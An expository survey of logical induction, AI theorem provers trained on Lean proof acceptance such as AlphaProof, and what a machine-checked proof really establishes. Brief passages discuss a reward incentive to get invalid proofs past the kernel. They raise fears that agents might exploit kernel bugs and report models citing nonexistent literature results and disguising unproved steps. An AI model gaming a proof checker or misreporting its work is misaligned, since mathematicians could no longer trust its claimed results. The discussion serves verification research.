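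"Logical Induction" models a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market with a share for every sentence. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75¢ corresponds to a probability of 75%. Each day a slow process publishes new theorems, and the prices can change. By day n, the process might have published all the theorems of Peano arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters.

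A trader is a program that places orders for shares each day. It may use any strategy it can work out in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a day's orders:

| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90¢ | buy 4 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5¢ | sell 3 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98¢ | sell 1 |

The trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so the orders cost $2.47. Once proofs of the facts about 1 + 1 reach the market, the four shares it bought are worth $4 and the three it sold are worth nothing. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes another $1 and makes a profit of 53¢; if it is false, the profit is $1.53.

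Nobody knows which of these it is, so the market values the trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world labels every sentence true or false, following the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agreeing with the theorems published so far. It may still contain contradictions that nobody has found.

A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its losses in any plausible world never exceed some fixed amount. For instance, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50¢ forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50, and it gains another 50¢ on every later day. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

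### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices. This is difficult because the traders' orders depend on the prices, and the program has to take those orders into account when it sets the prices. The proof therefore requires orders to vary continuously with prices. If a trader would buy a share at 49.9¢ and sell it at 50¢, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

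Suppose two traders, X and Y, trade shares that pay $1 if some very distant digit of π is a 7. At a price of p dollars, X orders 3 × (0.10 − p) shares and Y orders 0.50 − p, where a negative order is a sale. The orders add up to 0.80 − 4p, so the algorithm sets the price at 20¢, which makes the total zero, and X sells 0.3 shares to Y. X gains 6¢ if the digit is not a 7 and loses 24¢ if it is. Over many such digits, about one in ten of which is a 7, X gains an average of 3¢ per digit and Y loses the same amount.

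Each trader has a budget, and the algorithm scales down any order that could exceed it. Once Y's losses have shrunk its orders to a tenth of their original size, the combined order is 0.35 − 3.1p and the price is about 11¢. As Y runs out of money, the price approaches 10¢.

With many sentences, the algorithm needs prices that balance all the orders at once. One rule for adjusting prices is to raise each sentence's price by the number of shares the traders want to buy, or lower it by the number they want to sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, either the traders' orders for a sentence cancel out, or the traders want to buy it at $1 or sell it at $0, which can't make a profit. A program can search for fractions close enough to these prices that all the traders together gain at most 2^−n dollars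 on day n, in any world. Their total gain over all days is therefore less than $1.

To include every efficient trader, the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and stops each program at its limit. On day n, the first n traders on the list take part. Each trades separately with budgets of $1, $2 and so on, and the algorithm multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^−(k+b). With these weights, all the traders together can lose at most $2.

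Now suppose an efficient trader could exploit the market. Its losses would stay within some budget, and its gains under that budget would have no limit. Multiplying those gains by a fixed weight would not limit them, and the other traders' losses could not cancel them out, so the combined gain would have no limit. But the combined gain is less than $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

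### What the prices learn

Many properties follow from the criterion, usually because a trader could exploit any market that lacked them. If a price kept moving between 40¢ and 60¢, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining about 20¢ each time. So every price must approach a limit. This holds whatever order a program publishes the theorems in, so the adversary who chooses the proofs can't keep the prices swinging for ever.

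If two sentences cannot both be true but cost 70¢ and 60¢, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.30 and will owe at most $1. In the limit, the prices therefore obey all the usual rules of probability, and every theorem has probability 1. Mercier and colleagues later showed that probabilities like these can exist only as a limit.

A theorem's price can also approach $1 before the market receives a proof. Suppose an efficient program prints a sequence of theorems, one a day, whose proofs get longer so quickly that they reach the market only after many years. The price of the nth theorem is still close to $1 by day n, and the error shrinks to zero as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

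If no efficient program can predict a sequence of digits of π better than chance, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10¢ along the sequence. But a reasoner that always answered "one in ten" would fail the criterion, because an efficient program can calculate the nth digit of π by day n, and a trader could use it to buy the true statements at 10¢ and wait for the proofs. The criterion therefore favors more definite probabilities where efficient calculation can provide them.

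A logical inductor is also well calibrated, in that the proportion of true statements among those it prices near 80¢ settles near 80% if it settles at all. To show that such a proportion might not settle, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of 1, 10, 100 and more sentences, where all the sentences in a group are true if some unpredictable digit is even and false if it is odd. A price of 50¢ is right for each sentence. But if a group of a billion turns out true, at least nine-tenths of all the sentences so far are true, and the next group may reverse this.

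### Undecidable statements

For a statement that the theory neither proves nor refutes, the limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a statement fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share when the price dropped below 50¢, another below 25¢, another below 12.5¢ and so on, accumulating an unlimited number of shares for less than $1 in total. There is always a plausible world in which the statement is true and each share is worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market. By the same argument applied to the statement's negation, the price cannot approach $1.

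Simpler statements stay further from probabilities of 0 and 1. If the theory does not refute a statement, and the shortest program that prints the statement is k bits long, then the statement's limiting probability is at least C × 2^−k, where C is a positive constant that is the same for every statement.

Con(PA) is one of these undecidable statements, so a logical inductor that learns from PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent. On day n, it also assigns a probability to the weaker statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, where f is any computable function. That probability does approach 1 as n increases, however fast f grows. The same holds for ZFC, if ZFC is consistent, even though PA can't prove that it is.

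A program that assumed every theory was consistent until proved otherwise would do this equally well, but a logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists one inconsistent theory a day, then by day n the inductor gives a high probability to the nth theory being inconsistent, even if that theory's shortest contradiction is too long to have been found.

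Similarly, if ZFC is consistent, an inductor over ZFC comes to assign a low probability to the 215-state machine from the busy beaver competition halting within any computable number of steps. But it never assigns probability 1 to the machine running forever. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that theorems provide no evidence against nonstandard numbers, so some probability remains that the machine halts after a nonstandard number of steps.

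This is a real fault in an AI with the truth objective. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it, an inductor over PA will confirm case after case without ever approaching certainty about the conjecture. Gaifman's condition would fix this, but Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process converges to beliefs that satisfy the condition, avoid certainty about undecided statements and are even weakly consistent. One can instead condition an inductor's probabilities on Con(PA), which gives a logical inductor for PA plus Con(PA), but the original inductor provides no reason to assume Con(PA).

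### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A program can calculate the prices, so arithmetic can express statements about them. For each day n, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80¢. Traders should buy the sentence at 70¢, when it is true, and sell it at 90¢, when it is false.

As n grows, the price of the nth such sentence approaches 80¢, ending up so close that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be slightly above or below. This is possible because orders must vary continuously with price, so no trader can react to an arbitrarily small difference. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the exact price and find out whether the sentence was true.

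A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Its current probability for a statement approaches the probability it expects to have on a chosen later day. If it assumes that a statement will later get a probability above 95%, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 95%, even if its current probability for the statement is low. An agent that acts on proofs cannot trust its own later proofs in this way, because of the Löbian obstacle.

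The inductor's trust in its later prices can only be approximate. For example, a sentence can be constructed to be true exactly when its later price is below 50¢. If the later price is 50¢ or more, the sentence is false, so its probability conditional on such a price should be near zero, however high the price is. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state the result with a gradual threshold, which gives little weight to prices just above the limit. This lets the inductor rely on its later prices for ordinary questions without having to do so for paradoxical ones.

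This is trust in later judgments about mathematics. It does not settle whether an agent should trust a successor to act well, because a logical inductor makes no decisions, not even about which questions to consider.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these results concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so every price could be zero for the first billion years. The criterion therefore does not guarantee that the prices on any particular day are reasonable.

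The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches for prices by trying one list of fractions after another, and checks each list against every way of labelling the relevant sentences true or false. For 100 sentences there are about 10^30 labellings. Useful traders may have very little influence at first. The 300th trader on the list, with a budget of $1, starts with a weight of about 10^−91. Even if it doubled its money with every bet, it would need to win about 300 bets before its orders were comparable to those of an early trader.

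Researchers still treat it as a leading theory of logical uncertainty. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents it after discussing programs that each cooperate if they can prove the other will. These programs distinguish only between finding a proof within the time limit and not finding one. When the search runs out of time, they could act on a probability, but they would need a much faster method than this one to compute it.

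Mercier and colleagues list as an open problem how to define computable probabilities that learn logical facts. They suggest spreading probability over "impossible worlds", which may contain contradictions. They do not discuss logical induction, which solves part of the problem because the plausible worlds in Garrabrant and colleagues' market are already of this type. Logical induction does not resolve Mercier and colleagues' objection to probabilities that converge at an unknown rate.

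### What a probability for CH could mean

A logical inductor that uses ZFC as its theory also assigns a probability to the continuum hypothesis (CH). If ZFC is consistent, the limiting probability of CH is strictly between 0 and 1, but the value depends on details of the algorithm that have nothing to do with sets, such as the order in which it lists the traders.

Adding one trader can move the limiting probability of CH almost anywhere. Suppose the new trader buys CH whenever its price p is below $0.99, ordering 0.99 − p shares a day. We set prices as before, so all the traders together gain less than $1 in every world. The original traders can lose at most $2, so the new one can't gain more than $3 in the worlds where CH is true. It gains at least 1¢ per share in those worlds, so it never buys more than 300 shares. If the price settled below $0.99, the trader would keep buying and eventually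 exceed that limit, so the limiting probability of CH must be at least 99%. The new trader can never lose more than $300, so the proof that no efficient trader exploits the market still works. A trader that buys "not CH" instead would bring the probability of CH down to 1% or less.

The argument works for any undecidable statement, including Con(ZFC). An inductor over ZFC could end up assigning 99% probability to ZFC being inconsistent, while assigning a low probability to a contradiction appearing within any computable bound. No theorem of ZFC would ever refute that inconsistency claim. If the standard numbers are determinate, Con(ZFC) has a truth value, and the inductor could give the wrong one a probability near 1. So even for someone who believes in a single universe of sets, an inductor's probability for CH is no evidence about whether CH is true.

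If CH has no truth value, its share never pays out, and it is unclear what a price of 40¢ means. Under Gaifman's theorem, it can be read as the weight of the complete theories that contain CH. But the weights depend on the choice of algorithm, and some of these theories also contain false statements of arithmetic, such as "ZFC is inconsistent". Both facts count against interpreting the 40% as the share of universes where CH holds, as a believer in many universes might like to do.

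A logical inductor's probabilities for CH and "not CH" can't represent the view that there is no fact of the matter. ZFC proves "CH or not CH", so the two probabilities add up to 1 in the limit. A person who is unsure about pluralism might reasonably think it 30% likely that CH is true, 30% likely that it is false and 40% likely that it is neither, but the inductor has nowhere to put the last 40%. Feferman would reject the premise that "CH or not CH" holds.

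An AI can give more useful numbers by estimating the probability of CH given a further axiom. That probability is 1 given V = L and 0 given Martin's maximum. These values follow from proofs, so every logical inductor that gives the axiom a positive probability reaches the corresponding value in the limit. An AI could also forecast whether, by 2100, most set theorists will accept an axiom that implies CH, which a survey could check.

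## AI mathematicians rewarded for proofs, 2024 to 2026

Logical inductors are too slow to use in practice. The AI systems that now prove new theorems are based in large part on a simpler method, which uses the proof objective as a training signal. A program tries to prove a statement in Lean and is rewarded when the kernel accepts the proof.

### AlphaProof

A well-documented example is AlphaProof, described in Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had already taught itself chess and Go. Its training went as follows:

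1. A version of the Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. For each formal statement, AlphaProof searched through possible proof steps for a proof of the statement or a proof of its negation.
3. Whenever Lean verified a proof, the training procedure used it to reinforce the language model, which could then attempt harder problems.

The method searches for both a proof and a disproof of each problem, so mistranslated problems can still be useful for training. They are often false, but a verified disproof also earns a reward.

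At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of the problems and used them to continue its training.

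### AlphaProof Nexus

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, built a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus. The user supplies a theorem in Lean with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should be. A general language model writes part of a proof, Lean returns any error messages, and the model revises its attempt. The model can also hand a smaller goal to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A disproof shows that the model's plan relied on a false statement.

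A proof checker reports only pass or fail, so it can't distinguish a nearly finished attempt from a hopeless one. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had a cheaper model rank unfinished attempts by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and converted the rankings into Elo ratings, as in chess. The search used these ratings to choose which attempts to continue.

AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems from a list of questions that Paul Erdős and his collaborators had posed, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. One of the Erdős problems concerned sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem was whether such sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, once N is large. The system proved that they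 do not.

Special training in Lean seems to matter less as general models improve. A basic agent that used only a language model and Lean's error messages also solved all nine Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof on its own solved none of them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, reports a similar pattern on a fixed set of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems and the rest easier:

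| System | Proved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt without Lean | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, one attempt without Lean | 38.6% |
| AlphaProof, longer search | 48.7% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, development version | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Lean | 68% |

By November 2026 a free service could solve nearly all the problems in a standard university-level test. *Eureka* (2026) reports that an open-weight model with no special training for the task proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an American student competition. Open problems were much harder. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

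Some systems write proofs in ordinary language. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an OpenAI model solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems this way, and former medallists graded its answers. Human graders can judge whether an argument addresses the intended question, but their time is expensive and they can miss errors.

### What the reward does with an independent statement

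For a question whose answer nobody knows, *Formal Conjectures* gives a statement that a solver tries to prove or disprove. A proof either way counts only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, so a solver can't earn credit by adopting Martin's maximum as an axiom and deducing that the continuum hypothesis is false.

If Lean's theory is consistent, AlphaProof can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis (CH) in Lean, however long it searches. Lean's extra strength over ZFC comes from inaccessible cardinals, which leave CH open. The search therefore never produces a verified proof to reinforce the model. The system learns nothing about CH, not even that it is undecidable, because the search would fail in the same way on a theorem whose proof was merely too hard to find.

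An undecidable problem has arguably come up already. In 1968 Erdős and András Hajnal asked whether a graph with ℵ₂ points could need ℵ₂ colours to give neighbouring points different colours, even though every part of it with ℵ₁ points needs at most ℵ₀. A draft for *Formal Conjectures* labelled this an open research question. But James Baumgartner had shown in 1984 that ZFC, if consistent, can't rule out such a graph, and Matthew Foreman and Richard Laver showed in 1988 that ZFC can't prove that one exists, assuming that a very large cardinal is consistent. AlphaProof found an easy solution to the draft version, but only because the draft asked for exactly ℵ₀ colours instead of at most ℵ₀. With the wording corrected, a search for a proof or disproof will almost certainly never end.

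Lean can prove some statements that ZFC leaves open. Its theory proves that ZF is consistent, so an AI working in Lean could earn a reward for proving that a 215-state Turing machine that searches for contradictions in ZF runs forever. The AI would not need a separate reward for proving Goldbach's conjecture independent of Peano arithmetic, because such a proof would also prove the conjecture.

For the continuum hypothesis (CH), the designers would have to add a third target, "ZFC proves neither this statement nor its negation". This is an ordinary claim about formal proofs, and Han and van Doorn proved it for CH in Lean in 2020. An AI could earn rewards for such results, but it would probably need better tools first. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their system did best in areas where Lean's mathematical library is mature. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability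 Logic* lists a general framework for forcing among its current goals.

An AI cannot earn a reward for proving that a statement is independent of Lean's theory if the proof checker uses that same theory. For example, "Lean's theory does not prove the continuum hypothesis" implies that Lean's theory is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the theory cannot prove it. The AI could at most prove "if Lean's theory is consistent, it does not prove the continuum hypothesis". Whoever designs the reward has to decide whether to accept this conditional proof.

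### AI in proofs of independence

An AI has contributed to at least one new independence result. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) studied a learner that sees random examples from an unknown set, such as confirmed cases of a disease, but none from outside it. The learner must then choose a set close to the unknown one from a given family of sets.

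The family uses an infinite set A and extra points b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, called markers. It contains every single point and, for each marker, A together with that marker. Suppose the examples are many different points of A. A single point would be a poor answer, so the learner has to choose A with some marker, but the examples don't show which one. If it picks a marker at random from a long list, it will usually avoid any particular wrong one. Without randomness, it must choose based on the examples alone, and whether this can work depends on how large A is.

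The learner can fail if A is large enough. For a fixed number of examples, n, each group of n points in A can be labeled with the marker that the learner would choose. By the Erdős–Rado theorem, which extends Ramsey's theorem to infinitely many labels, a large enough A has an infinite part in which every group of n points has the same label. An adversary can draw the examples from this part, choose a target set with a different marker, and make the learner's marker a very common negative case. With probability at least three quarters, the learner is then wrong on at least half of all cases.

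The argument works for every n if A is at least as large as ℶ_ω, the limit of the sizes reached by starting with the whole numbers and repeatedly taking the set of all subsets. Ben-David and colleagues gave A the size ℵ_ω, the limit of ℵ₁, ℵ₂, ℵ₃ and so on. Under the generalised continuum hypothesis, the set of all subsets of an infinite set always has the next larger size, so the two limits are equal and every learner without randomness fails. In some other models of ZFC, ℵ_ω is smaller than ℶ_ω and a successful learner exists.

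Ben-David and colleagues developed most of the ideas, and GPT-6-Pro suggested using the Erdős–Rado theorem. The result should not worry anyone who trains real classifiers, because the possible examples a computer can store form a countable set, and for countable sets ZFC provides a criterion for which families have a successful deterministic learner.

AI systems have also worked on whether combinations of axioms are consistent. An earlier version of *On a local variant of the 12th Delfino problem* (2026) wrongly claimed that two properties of definable sets of real numbers could hold together. After many failed repairs, the author began to suspect that a related pair of properties contradict each other, and turned to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra proved the theorem that now replaces the claim. Searching for proofs is better suited to finding a contradiction than to showing that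 there is none, which usually requires constructing a model.

Proofs from September 2026, written entirely by GPT-6 Astra, show that in a model made by adding a new real number with Cohen's method of forcing, if a countable set is definable from ordinals, so are all its members. *The perfect set property for ordinal-definable sets in single-real extensions* (2026) contains a theorem that its author found while studying these proofs.

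### Beliefs about statements without proofs

Rewarding a system for accepted proofs does not train it to estimate well how likely a statement is to be true. When AlphaProof fails, it returns no such estimate. The Elo ratings in AlphaProof Nexus rank attempts against each other, so the best of several bad attempts could get a high rating.

Statements in the models' proof attempts are not reliable either. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated attempts on a sample of problems that their system had failed to solve. In several cases, the system left a step unproved and claimed it was an established result in the literature, but no such result existed. It also tended to restate the whole problem in a slightly different form as a single unproved step, even when told not to. The kernel rejected these attempts, but a user who asked the same model for its opinion would not have the kernel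 to check the answer.

Open problems can be used to test a model's calibration, because some of them get settled. *Formal Conjectures* includes a fixed set of 100 statements listed as open, 17 of which have since been reclassified as solved. Three of the 17 turned out to have been settled in the literature already. If someone had recorded a model's probabilities when the set was fixed, they could now score the model on the other 14. The sample would be biased towards easier problems, and it could never include a statement independent of the accepted axioms.

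Such a test would also have to allow for translation errors. An audit of the solved problems used for the table above found that 14 of the 100 Lean statements did not match their sources, and 4 were unprovable as written. A model that judged the intended problem correctly could lose points because the Lean version differed.

Asking a language model whether the continuum hypothesis has a truth value is less informative than surveying philosophers. The model's training data include arguments on both sides, and its developers may have trained it to sound balanced. A survey records what philosophers concluded after thinking about the question, though a majority would not settle it.

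### Solving problems and understanding them

Some developers have stated aims broader than proving theorems. When Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the company said it wanted to understand the true nature of the universe. That aim is closer to the truth objective than to the proof objective, but it provides no test of success. In mathematics, a proof checker is still the easiest test to automate.

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the race to solve them harms mathematics.

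Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, similarly distinguish knowledge from understanding. They count a result as knowledge once the community has both the result and the evidence for it. Understanding requires grasping how the ideas depend on each other well enough to ask useful questions about them. If Lean verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, mathematicians would have grounds for accepting the theorem, but the verification alone would not explain why the argument works.

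Others put more weight on the results. Hadari and Koberda report that some mathematicians welcomed OpenAI's October release because it promised so many new theorems. Runge's *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) proposes separating the two goals, with papers helping people understand mathematics and a publicly governed AI measuring progress. To test the AI, one would remove a known theorem from its data and estimate the probability that it proves the theorem within a given computing budget. A new paper would earn credit for raising such probabilities or reducing the computation needed.

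Runge's measure would reward more than the number of theorems. A definition that shortened many proofs would score well, and a proof of independence could also count, since it would save the AI from a search that can't succeed. But an explanation that helped only human readers would earn nothing, so the measure would leave out much of what the medallists value.

Hadari and Koberda suggest a different use for AI, which they call natural mathematics. Researchers would set up several communities of AI systems with different concepts and standards, and compare the mathematics they develop. This could test Hamkins's suggestion that what set theorists find obvious depends partly on their training. If communities with very different starting points kept adopting axioms that refute CH, those axioms would be harder to dismiss as a local habit. The systems would have to begin without human set theory,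 though, because training on existing papers would pass on the preferences of the people who wrote them.

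## What a machine-checked proof establishes, up to the Riemann hypothesis in 2026

When Lean accepts a proof, all that has strictly happened is that a program ran on a computer and reported no error. To conclude that the theorem is true, one also has to trust that:

- the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean;
- the kernel's code accepts only proofs that obey the rules of Lean's logic;
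- the compiler translated this code correctly and the hardware ran it correctly;
- the logic is consistent or, for some theorems, sound.

These assumptions matter more when an AI writes the proof. A system rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof gains as much from getting an invalid proof accepted as from proving the theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit faults in the software. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

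### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained on the blog Xena what to find out before believing a theorem because "the proof is checked in Lean". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises his four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
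3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a fault in the kernel?

Software can help with the last three, but a person has to compare the formal statement with the informal one. In Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's last theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The slip is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, as with Karazoupis's misleading "Goldbach conjecture", which passed six kernel checks.

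Some formal statements are too long to check at a glance. Stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, does not yet contain. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family.

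He considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. If a faulty definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But this reasoning does not rule out a definition that covers too much. If one entry on the list accidentally included every finite group, the theorem would be trivially true.

Compiling a large project takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to make claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

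Code that compiles can still prove the wrong theorem, for example by redefining a symbol in the statement. To guard against this, someone writes the intended statement in a separate file, using only trusted definitions, and a program called comparator checks that the code proves exactly that statement.

Buzzard applied his questions to OpenAI's release of October 2026. Around 45% of its 722 papers came with some Lean code, and the three papers that OpenAI later retracted had none. He counted 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said the code covered everything. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures among the other papers, but for many of them nobody had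 yet run all the tests. Other counts of the release differ. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), for example, gives 706 results.

A paper can be wrong even when the formal proof that accompanies it is correct and proves the right theorem. Torres describes how Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen studied OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Readers can rely on the Lean proof to know whether the theorem is true, but they still have to check any step they want to reuse from the paper.

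### How strong Lean's logic is

In Lean, every type itself has a type. A single type of all types would lead to a contradiction similar to Russell's paradox, so Lean has an infinite series of universes. The lowest contains the propositions, the next contains ordinary types such as the type of whole numbers, and each universe is a member of the one above it.

In 2019 Mario Carneiro showed how to interpret this system in set theory. A false proposition becomes the empty set, and a true one becomes a set with one member. Each higher universe becomes the collection of all sets that appear before some inaccessible cardinal. Lean lets users combine a family of types into a new type in the same universe, and the sets that appear before an inaccessible cardinal can be combined in the same way.

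Let ZFC∞ be ZFC plus, for each number n, an axiom stating that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Carneiro's interpretation shows that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC∞ is. Benjamin Werner had proved the converse for a closely related type theory in 1997, by constructing sets as trees.

This leaves open whether the two systems prove the same theorems. ZFC and ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent" are also either both consistent or both inconsistent, but a proof in the second theory would persuade nobody. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino proved that Lean's logic and ZFC∞ have the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, which consists of statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

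The phrase "the same statement" needs care because set theory and Lean construct the whole numbers differently. Set theory defines them as the finite ordinals, and Lean defines them as a type generated by zero and "the next number after". Lean can also construct a model of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" holds. That model's finite ordinals do not match Lean's whole numbers, so a statement that holds for those ordinals may not hold for Lean's numbers.

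Bresolin and Mamino therefore had to show that the numbers match in the models they used:

1. Suppose ZFC∞ proves a statement. The proof uses only finitely many of the axioms about inaccessible cardinals, so the statement holds in one of Werner's models inside Lean. Lean proves that the finite ordinals of this model, and the sets of them, correspond one to one with Lean's whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lean therefore proves the original statement. Lean has checked this correspondence.
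2. Suppose Lean proves a statement. Carneiro's interpretation turns the proof into an argument in set theory with finitely many inaccessible cardinals. In that interpretation, Lean's whole numbers become an exact copy of the finite ordinals, so ZFC∞ proves the statement too.

Rute (2025), in *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, had raised the question on a Lean forum, where James Hanson and others sketched a similar argument. The result requires a separate axiom for each n. A single axiom stating that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals would prove that ZFC∞, and therefore Lean's logic, is consistent, which is an arithmetical statement that Lean cannot prove.

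Second-order arithmetic can express most statements about primes. It can also express much of analysis, because a set of whole numbers can encode a real number or a continuous function. It can't express statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers, so it can't express the continuum hypothesis.

Someone who believes that inaccessible cardinals exist can accept any arithmetical theorem that Lean proves. Someone who accepts ZFC but doubts these cardinals has less reason to accept them all, because Lean proves some arithmetical statements that ZFC does not, such as Con(ZFC). This person could check which universes a proof uses, since a proof confined to low universes needs few inaccessible cardinals or none. They could also accept that ZFC∞ is consistent without believing that its cardinals exist, and its consistency is enough to justify some theorems. Someone who suspects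 that ZFC∞ is inconsistent has to suspect the same of Lean's logic.

### Proving a proof checker correct

John Harrison tried in 2006 to verify HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of only about 400 lines, using HOL Light itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that HOL Light's logic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Harrison therefore used the ordinary logic to prove that a weaker version, without the axiom that an infinite set exists, is consistent. He then added an axiom asserting that a much larger set exists, and used this stronger logic to prove that the ordinary one is consistent.

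Both proofs use a theory stronger than the one they prove consistent, so a sceptic about infinite sets learns nothing new about them. But a programming mistake in the kernel would probably have blocked both proofs, regardless of how many sets exist. Harrison verified a detailed model of the kernel rather than the running code, and left out the part that handles definitions.

According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a fault in Lean 3's kernel that let a false theorem through. Lean 4 added features to the kernel, mostly for speed, and these introduced a few such faults. Some of the additions also changed the logic enough that Carneiro's consistency proof no longer applied directly.

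Lean4Lean, Carneiro's response, is a second checker written in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel. Because Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, Carneiro could also begin to prove in Lean that the checker follows the rules. This work revealed a fault in the official kernel, but it did not yet cover the rules for inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to construct their members.

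The gap mattered in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1 always leads to 1, whatever positive whole number one starts from. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, although it was invalid. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel omitted a check on certain inductive types. He stresses that this was a mistake in the code, not a flaw in the theory. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a minimal example.

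A slightly out-of-date version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, also accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated fault. Using two checkers normally makes an undetected error much less likely. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a bad proof, both would accept it about one time in a million. This calculation fails if someone looks for faults in both checkers and combines them. Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel because it copied that part of the kernel's design. De Moura notes that finishing the verification of Lean4Lean would have exposed the fault.

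An AI specialised in cybersecurity then helped find further mistakes in the official kernel, all of which nanoda would have caught. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people began to fear an AI agent might exploit a kernel fault instead of writing the proof its user wanted. He had not seen an agent attempt this without an explicit request, but he thought the real solution was a checker proved never to accept a false theorem.

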